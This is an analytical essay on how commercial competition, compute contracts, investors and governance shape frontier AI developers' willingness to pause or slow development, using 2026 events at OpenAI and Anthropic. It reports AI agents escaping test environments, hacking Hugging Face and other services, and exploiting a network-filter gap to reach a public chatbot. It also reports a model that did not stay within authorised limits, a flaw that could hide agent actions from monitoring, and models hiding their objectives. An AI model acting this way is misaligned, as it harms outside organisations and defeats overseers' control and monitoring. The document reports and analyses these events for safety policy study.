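A new rival may not believe an established company's threat to fight it. The economist Avinash Dixit showed in *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence* (1980) how spending money in advance can make the threat credible.

Suppose each unit of a product needs $30 of capacity and costs another $10 to make, and a new rival's arrival would push the price down to $25. A company that had not yet bought capacity would lose $15 on each unit, so it would not compete. A company that has already paid for its capacity can no longer save the $30, so it keeps producing because each unit earns $15 more than its running costs. A rival that foresees this will stay out, because the price would not cover its full cost of $40.

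Take-or-pay contracts have a similar effect on AI companies. Anthropic has to pay for its chips even when they are idle, so using them to answer more questions would cost it very little. A rival should therefore expect Anthropic to cut prices before it gives up customers. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had raised $141 billion by late October and still had $131 billion, so its commitment was mostly contracts rather than money already spent.

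But Dixit's argument works only if the company has no better use for its capacity and cannot easily get out of paying for it. Anthropic can cancel its SpaceXAI contracts in 2027, for example, and could sublet some chips. If another company would pay $20 for capacity that cost $30, Anthropic would give up $20 by using it, and its threat to fight on would be less credible. Since TPUs are hard to sublet, Dixit's argument fits Anthropic's TPU leases better than its other contracts.

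Dixit also assumes that one company invests first and its rival then decides whether to enter. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are already in the market, and each is adding capacity. Large commitments by all of them are more likely to cause a price war than to make anyone leave. A newcomer without xAI's money might still be deterred from entering.

A developer that has signed a contract to pay for compute can use the chips for safety research, but that research brings in little revenue to pay for them. The contract therefore gives the developer a stronger reason to keep selling and releasing models than to test them for longer.

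### Anthropic's 2026 policy revision

In September 2023 Anthropic became the first company to publish a policy on catastrophic risks from its own models. The company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24, dropped that promise.

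Anthropic gives a reason that resembles the logic of race models. It writes that if one developer paused while the rest continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. It adds that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, as saying that it made little sense to make such promises alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

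In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons other than competition. It said that it often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that the US government had put competitiveness ahead of safety. One company might also be unable to achieve some of the strongest safeguards alone. For example, security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers would probably require help from national security agencies.

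The new policy replaces the pledge with three promises that depend on competitors.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It alone has, or is about to have, a model that could greatly speed up AI research | To delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it has a significant lead |
| Every rival with such a model can make that case | To match or exceed the rivals' safety, and to delay until it can |
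| A rival has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The table contains no promise to delay when a careless rival is close behind, which is also the case where the formula s = Δ/e gives the lowest safety. By July 2026 Anthropic had revised the policy four more times, and version 3.4 still included the appendix on competitors.

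But the change was smaller than it looked. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that the second version already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent ones. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause under the old policy. That policy also gave the company a reason to deny that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could trigger a pause. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and now publishes regular reports on the overall risk from its models.

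The revision is good evidence that Anthropic expects competition to limit how careful it can be, but weaker evidence that competition had already made the company less careful. Williams and Freund think dropping the pledge makes it more likely that Anthropic will release a model with unacceptable risks. They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

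Anthropic's claim that a pause by one company would achieve little has some theoretical support. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three developers during the period in which AI goes from automating programming to surpassing human scientists in every field. In the model, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe if the developers race. A common limit on the share of compute they use for capability research would lengthen it to 69 months and cut the risk to about 4%. If only one developer keeps to the limit, its rivals slow down less than they would under a common limit, and the industry gets only part of the benefit.

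In the same model, requiring every developer to devote 25% of its compute to safety, up from 5%, would lower the risk only to 54% if they kept racing. That is a much smaller reduction than a slower pace would achieve.

These numbers illustrate a scenario and are not estimates. The 18 months and the 75% come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which offered them as judgments in a worked example. Gan assumes that racing developers spend half their compute on capability research, and sets the strength of competition to produce that share. At that share, a month's delay would lower the cumulative hazard, Gan's measure of danger, by 0.083. Even without competition, developers would reject a month's delay that lowered the hazard by less than 0.0075, because they are impatient and each bears only part of the danger. Gan attributes the rest of their reluctance to delay to competition,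 so the finding that competition matters most depends heavily on the assumed share of compute.

Gan's model also shows that close rivals are not always dangerous. If every developer published its capability research at once, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the coordinated pace. In Armstrong et al.'s race model, close rivals are dangerous because either can still win by reducing its safety effort.

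### Has competition shortened testing?

If competition makes developers less careful, they might spend less time testing each model. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* summarises a Financial Times report that testers had six months for OpenAI's GPT-4 but only days for o3. People involved said the tests were less thorough and had too few resources. Sources said OpenAI wanted to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI.

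Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some testers now get days instead of weeks with a model before its release. They often share a single connection with a usage limit, so they cannot run large tests in the time they have.

Testers need the lost time to improve their methods. With three weeks or less, outside testers usually cannot design new tests, build the software a model needs to show its full ability, or repeat tests that failed, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026). A model may then score low only because the test was poor.

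These accounts do not establish how much testing time has fallen across the industry, or how much of the fall competition caused. GPT-4 was a new generation of model, and a smaller update may need fewer new tests. Developers have also automated some testing, so a day of testing may now cover more than it did in 2023. Frequent releases also leave less time to test each one, though competition is probably one reason they are frequent.

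No published study seems to track testing time across companies and years. Better data would be easy to collect. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological dangers, asks developers to state how long their safety teams had to consider the results before release. If all developers did so, researchers could check whether that time shrinks when a rival releases a strong model.

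In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired 338 participants in a game where each player chose between safe and unsafe development in every round. A safe choice moved the player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved the player forward one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff, but it also raised the chance of a setback if the player won or tied. That chance could reach 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

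The researchers found no difference in how careful players were when the maximum risk was 90% and when it was 60%, though they had predicted more care at 90%. Players' general attitude to risk did not predict their choices either.

An unplanned analysis found that players copied their rivals. The odds that a player would choose the unsafe option were about 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the opponent had chosen it in the previous round. There is weaker evidence for the idea that gave the paper its title, that falling behind makes people reckless. After both players had chosen the safe option, being a step ahead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, but this result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another.

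Players also risked only their own winnings. An AI company's mistakes can hurt its rivals and strangers as well, which gives it less reason to be careful. But a company answers to lawyers, regulators and customers.

### Reasons a race might reward safety

Competition does not always reduce safety. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems can change the outcome. In the model by Jensen and colleagues, θ is low or negative when the market rewards only safe products. Their example is self-driving cars, which few people would buy if they crashed often. More investment in such a market could improve both performance and safety. Businesses that buy AI agents have similar reasons to prefer reliable ones, except where the danger falls mainly on other people.

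Liability could make developers bear more of those dangers. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that competition is causing a race to the bottom, and proposes that governments require frontier developers to insure against catastrophes. Insurers would then demand minimum safety measures from every developer, so a careful one would lose less by adopting them. The largest accidents might still be uninsurable.

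A good reputation can also encourage rivals to copy safety measures. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published policies similar to Anthropic's within months of the original, and Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have followed. But publishing a policy costs much less than delaying a model, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds limited evidence on how well such voluntary measures work over time.

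The single-winner assumption is the easiest part of viewing AI development as a race to criticise, because OpenAI and Anthropic both earn billions and share many customers. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) presents a race model that fits such a market better, because teams in it share the benefits in proportion to their speed.

Suppose two equally fast developers split a market evenly, and a developer that skips precautions becomes 1.5 times as fast. If only one skips them, its share rises from 50% to 60%. If doing so also risks a setback that would wipe out its earnings, as in the earlier model in *To regulate or not* (2019), skipping precautions pays only when the chance of a setback is below one in six. If the faster developer took the whole market instead, skipping them would pay whenever that chance was below one in two. Sharing the market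 therefore makes skipping precautions much less tempting, provided that the developer bears the losses from its own mistakes.

But developers' choices depend on the rewards they expect, which may differ from those in today's market. Anthropic, for example, says it expects to lose unless it can use AI to improve AI. A company that expects this may act as if only one company can win, even while it and its rivals are all gaining customers.

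## Investors, fixed bills and the 2026 pauses

OpenAI halted training of its most capable models twice in the summer and autumn of 2026, even though its costs were about twice its revenue and it had strong financial reasons to continue. But neither general halt lasted more than about two weeks, and a developer that can afford a halt of that length may not have the money to stop for a year.

### What the developers stopped

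In July, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They also hacked four services that OpenAI did not name, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then checked each type of work before allowing that work to resume.

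On August 7 OpenAI decided that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in its safety policy. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives this as one reason for a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release. The company also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, which it restarted on August 28. Smaller training runs, tests, other research and customer products continued. A significant number of Astra experiments stayed on hold until OpenAI could move them to more secure systems, and it moved safety work first. Safety researchers therefore probably had a larger share of the usable capacity for a few weeks than before.

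The September pause began with a smaller escape. On September 20 an agent in training was supposed to search an offline copy of the web for a person matching some biographical clues. Its search tool returned irrelevant results, so it tried to reach other search engines and eventually used a gap in OpenAI's network filter to contact a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* reports that OpenAI stopped that run first. The company later paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. It also gave up training the model involved, even though the training process had correctly penalised the escape.

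OpenAI announced the training pause hours after disclosing unexpected behaviour by its agents on federal websites (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). In its own report, OpenAI names the September 20 escape as the cause.

OpenAI resumed training on October 1 but did not say so until October 23, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* counts the 11 days from the day of the escape. The wider halt started later. If it began when OpenAI announced it, around September 25, it lasted about six days.

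Outsiders cannot easily judge whether that was long enough. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told both organisations that it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but neither had verified the fixes.

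OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In late September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the model because it did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI confirmed in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had held the model back to meet its safety standards. Shelving a finished model costs more than delaying an experiment, because the developer has already paid for the training and loses the sales. But OpenAI could still sell GPT-6 Astra, which it had released weeks earlier.

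Anthropic's halt was narrower. The company said at the end of August that it had suspended higher-risk reinforcement learning environments (simulated tasks in which a model practises) for several weeks and stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities. It could keep training on the other environments. Its models, like OpenAI's, had taken unauthorised actions on other organisations' websites, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.

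Most of these pauses came after a company's models had accessed systems they were not supposed to reach. Another break-in could have led to lawsuits and new regulation, so pausing was partly in the companies' commercial interest. A harder test would be a long delay over a danger that had not yet harmed anyone, while a rival was ahead. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra comes closest, because the company acted on internal tests before the model was on sale.

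### The price of idle chips

OpenAI says that its new security measures brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gives no amount. Anthropic's filings allow a rough estimate for a company of similar size. Of its compute and infrastructure commitments, The Tech Portal reports, $69.8 billion falls due within twelve months, or about $1.34 billion a week. About two-thirds of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use. If that share of its contracted capacity stood idle for two weeks, the wasted amount would be

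$1.34 billion × 2 × 2/3 = about $1.8 billion

Anthropic would owe this money with or without a pause, so stopping its research for two weeks would not leave it with less cash, though it would lose the research that the money was meant to buy. Fixed bills are therefore a serious obstacle to a short halt in training only when the halt also reduces sales.

The $1.8 billion is also an upper bound on the waste. It is based on an average for a year in which Anthropic's capacity will grow. At the third quarter's actual compute bill of $9.9 billion, it would be about $1.0 billion. The two-thirds for internal use also includes employees' ordinary work with Claude, which could continue.

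Some of the chips could serve customers instead. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned almost $7 of revenue for every dollar of compute that served paying customers. At that rate, redirecting only about 15% of the idle capacity would earn back the $1.8 billion. In practice it would earn less, because additional customers may pay less than the average one and few businesses plan around two weeks of extra supply. But Anthropic did have a use for spare chips, since it bought $5 billion of expensive short-notice capacity in the third quarter.

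The chips could also be used for safety work instead of sitting idle. Around its September pause, OpenAI spent what Business Standard calls a vast amount of computing power on agents that searched its training systems for weaknesses. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and several ways to reach the live internet.

### Lost time and permanent safeguards

Falling behind may cost a company more than leaving its chips idle. Suppose Anthropic's annualised revenue grows from $81 billion by 4.5% a month, the pace needed to reach its forecast for 2028. Suppose also that all the growth depends on new models. If a two-week halt delayed every later model by two weeks, revenue over the first year would be about 2.2% lower, a loss of $2.3 billion. The company would lose a similar percentage every year until it caught up.

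Customers who left for a rival in the meantime would add to that loss. Yeni Şafak reports that none of the paid models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has led the market for long, and that the best open models are about four months behind. If a developer held back its new models for four months, a free alternative could therefore become about as good as the product it was still selling. If its rivals paused too, it would lose much less, though open models would still catch up.

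The delay also depends on which work stops. A two-week halt in a training run can delay a release by two weeks, but researchers who can still run small experiments may make up some of that time. If the halt prevents a break-in that would have forced a longer halt, the developer may lose less time overall.

Permanent safeguards can cost more than a short pause. OpenAI now monitors all tool-using training and tests of its strongest models, and estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the inference it covers. If Anthropic had the same overhead on half of its $69.8 billion of capacity, it would pay about $7 billion a year, nearly four times the cost of the idle fortnight. The one-half share is an assumption, and OpenAI says the overhead varies widely between tasks. OpenAI has also decided to train frontier models without live internet access for now, which may make it harder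 to teach them some online work.

A long pause would give a developer time to cut its bills. Anthropic's SpaceXAI contracts, for example, will cost about $3.1 billion a month, and it can give notice on them from early 2027. But a rival could then rent the same chips, and Anthropic might have to pay more to replace them after the pause.

### Who can order a pause

At OpenAI, fairly junior employees can briefly stop a training run. When the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

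Longer pauses need senior approval. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject its advice. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions. OpenAI was rewriting the framework by August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), but in November the company still described the same group and committee. The committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. The foundation has no outside shareholders, but it owns a large stake in OpenAI, so a costly pause could reduce the wealth it plans to give away.

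Anthropic divides control among several groups. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the company created five classes of shares and sold only one to the public.

| Who | What they control | What they cannot do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Seven co-founders, through one Class F share | 50.1% of votes on general shareholder matters | Choose the majority of the board |
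| Long-Term Benefit Trust, through one Class T share | Four of seven board seats | Run the company or dismiss the chief executive directly |
| Holders of Class A shares, including the public | 49.9% of votes on general matters | Outvote the founders |

Each founder has one vote on how to use the founders' 50.1%, so Dario Amodei does not control it alone. A majority usually decides, according to Libnanews' account of the final prospectus. If the founders cannot form a majority, their block generally follows the votes of the Class A shareholders, so a split among the founders could let investors decide. The founders keep their 50.1% even if Anthropic issues more stock, but the company begins to phase it out if fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row.

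Managers, not shareholders, normally decide whether to train a model, and the board can overrule or replace them. The founders' votes therefore do most to protect the managers from an investor revolt, while the trust could force a pause by electing directors who wanted one.

Anthropic's trust might not find it easy to impose a pause. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes the arrangement in early October, before the listing, when one of the trust's four seats was vacant and the chief executive could break a tied vote. The trust's three directors could not then have imposed a pause without another director's support. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust, which he regards as a body for good governance rather than AI safety.

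Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh its public mission and the people it affects against shareholders' financial interests. Anthropic has warned investors that this purpose could lead it to delay or abandon business opportunities, even at the expense of near-term shareholder value, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* The legal form gives directors room to pause but doesn't specify when they should.

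### Amodei's promise and the prospectus

In September Amodei proposed three ways to slow frontier AI development: outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination between developers, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Amodei made a broader promise when the company's shares began trading on November 19. Hindustan Times quotes him as saying that Anthropic would pace the training and release of its models, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe". He added that the company would not bend to business or political pressure.

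Mowshowitz reads the prospectus differently, concluding that Anthropic will let the evaluators in but will not take the other steps to slow down unless the whole industry takes part. He also thinks the company plays down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety.

Amodei's promise and the condition Mowshowitz describes can be consistent, because the promise covers an unsafe model while the condition covers the speed of the whole field. A developer can refuse to release a model it thinks is unsafe and still develop the next safe one as fast as possible. The wording others quote from the filing fits this interpretation, because Anthropic tells investors that its safeguards may cost it something even if others do not slow down.

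But Amodei's promise conflicts with Anthropic's safety policy when a careless rival is close behind. He made no exception for rivals. In February, however, the company dropped its general pledge to pause, and its new policy doesn't promise to delay in that case. The promise was also made in a speech, which is harder to enforce than a written policy, and it lets the company decide when it has enough "confidence". If Anthropic had to choose between waiting and keeping up with a reckless competitor, the policy would be the better guide to its commitments.

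Governments could make an industry-wide slowdown easier, but the US government seemed unwilling in 2026. After agreeing with China's president to share information on AI dangers, President Trump said the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes", according to Condon.

Anthropic has accepted losses on principle before. It refused to let the US military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and in February Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the Department of War also labelled the company a national security risk, a decision Anthropic is still fighting in court. The refusal is evidence that the company will give up sales, but it came before Anthropic had public shareholders, and the company could still sell to other customers.

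A more direct test came within days of the listing, when Anthropic postponed its next model to January while it moved more than 100 employees to safety-related work. The delay of a month or two was short, but Anthropic chose it when new shareholders were watching the company most closely.

### What investors were told to expect

Nearly a third of Anthropic's prospectus is about risks. The company warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and says that some people inside it share this concern. It reports that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, so its ability to measure their alignment may decline.

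These warnings may make a pause slightly easier to defend, because an investor who bought shares after reading that safety could delay products will find it harder to claim that the company hid the risk. But a warning does not oblige anyone to act on it, and the finance professor Jay Ritter told CBS News that companies going public routinely list every danger they can think of. David Hsu of the Wharton business school told the same outlet that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race while admitting that capability could outpace safety.

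### Cash reserves and shareholder pressure

Amodei argues that the share sale makes restraint easier, because a company with more money can better resist commercial pressure. The money does give Anthropic a lot of time. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and expects to keep about $117 billion from the share sale after costs. Investors cannot take this money back, so Anthropic's cash did not shrink when its shares fell from $111.50 at the first day's open to $88.91 at the second day's close.

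The table estimates how long the combined $249 billion would last if Anthropic stopped growing in October 2026. It assumes contract payments of about $71 billion in the first year and an average of $117 billion a year after that, plus other costs at the third quarter's rate of $31 billion a year.

| Annual revenue | First-year shortfall | Yearly shortfall afterwards | Money runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
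| $81 billion, as in October | $21 billion | $67 billion | Early 2031 |
| $61 billion, a quarter less | $41 billion | $87 billion | Early 2030 |
| $40 billion, half as much | $61 billion | $108 billion | Mid-2029 |

Anthropic could therefore survive a pause of many months even if it lost half its sales. The estimate leaves out new borrowing and any contracts Anthropic cancels, which would make the money last longer, and short-notice compute, which would make it run out sooner.

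Investors bought the shares because they expected revenue to grow, so a company whose sales did not grow for a year would lose much of its market value, even if it survived. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expected the listing to put increasing pressure on Anthropic's unusual governance. Public shareholders have too few votes to apply that pressure directly, but a falling share price affects people who do have influence.

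Employees are the most important of these shareholders, because Anthropic pays them partly in shares. If the price collapsed during a long pause, researchers could leave for a rival that was still growing, and Anthropic would have to issue far more shares to replace them. The founders would also lose money. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists about 245 million shares for Dario Amodei, so a 10% fall from $88.91 a share would cost him around $2.2 billion on paper, although the founders have pledged to give away most of their wealth. Suppliers that bought shares, such as Nvidia and Broadcom, could lose money on both the shares and future equipment orders.

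OpenAI's experience suggests that investors tolerate short pauses. It had still raised $11 billion by early November, after two halts and a shelved model. That was less than it had planned, but AI shares had fallen generally, so the pauses may not have contributed to the shortfall. OpenAI also paused even though it depends on new capital far more than Anthropic does. Whether a developer halts for a few weeks seems to depend less on its cash reserves than on whether its leaders think the danger is serious.

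A long pause will become harder for Anthropic as time passes. Sale restrictions on most of its existing shareholders last up to 180 days, so by mid-May 2027 many employees will be able to sell their shares if they expect a delay to lower the price. Anthropic's contract payments also rise sharply from October 2027, so it will then need much higher sales to pay for a pause out of its income.
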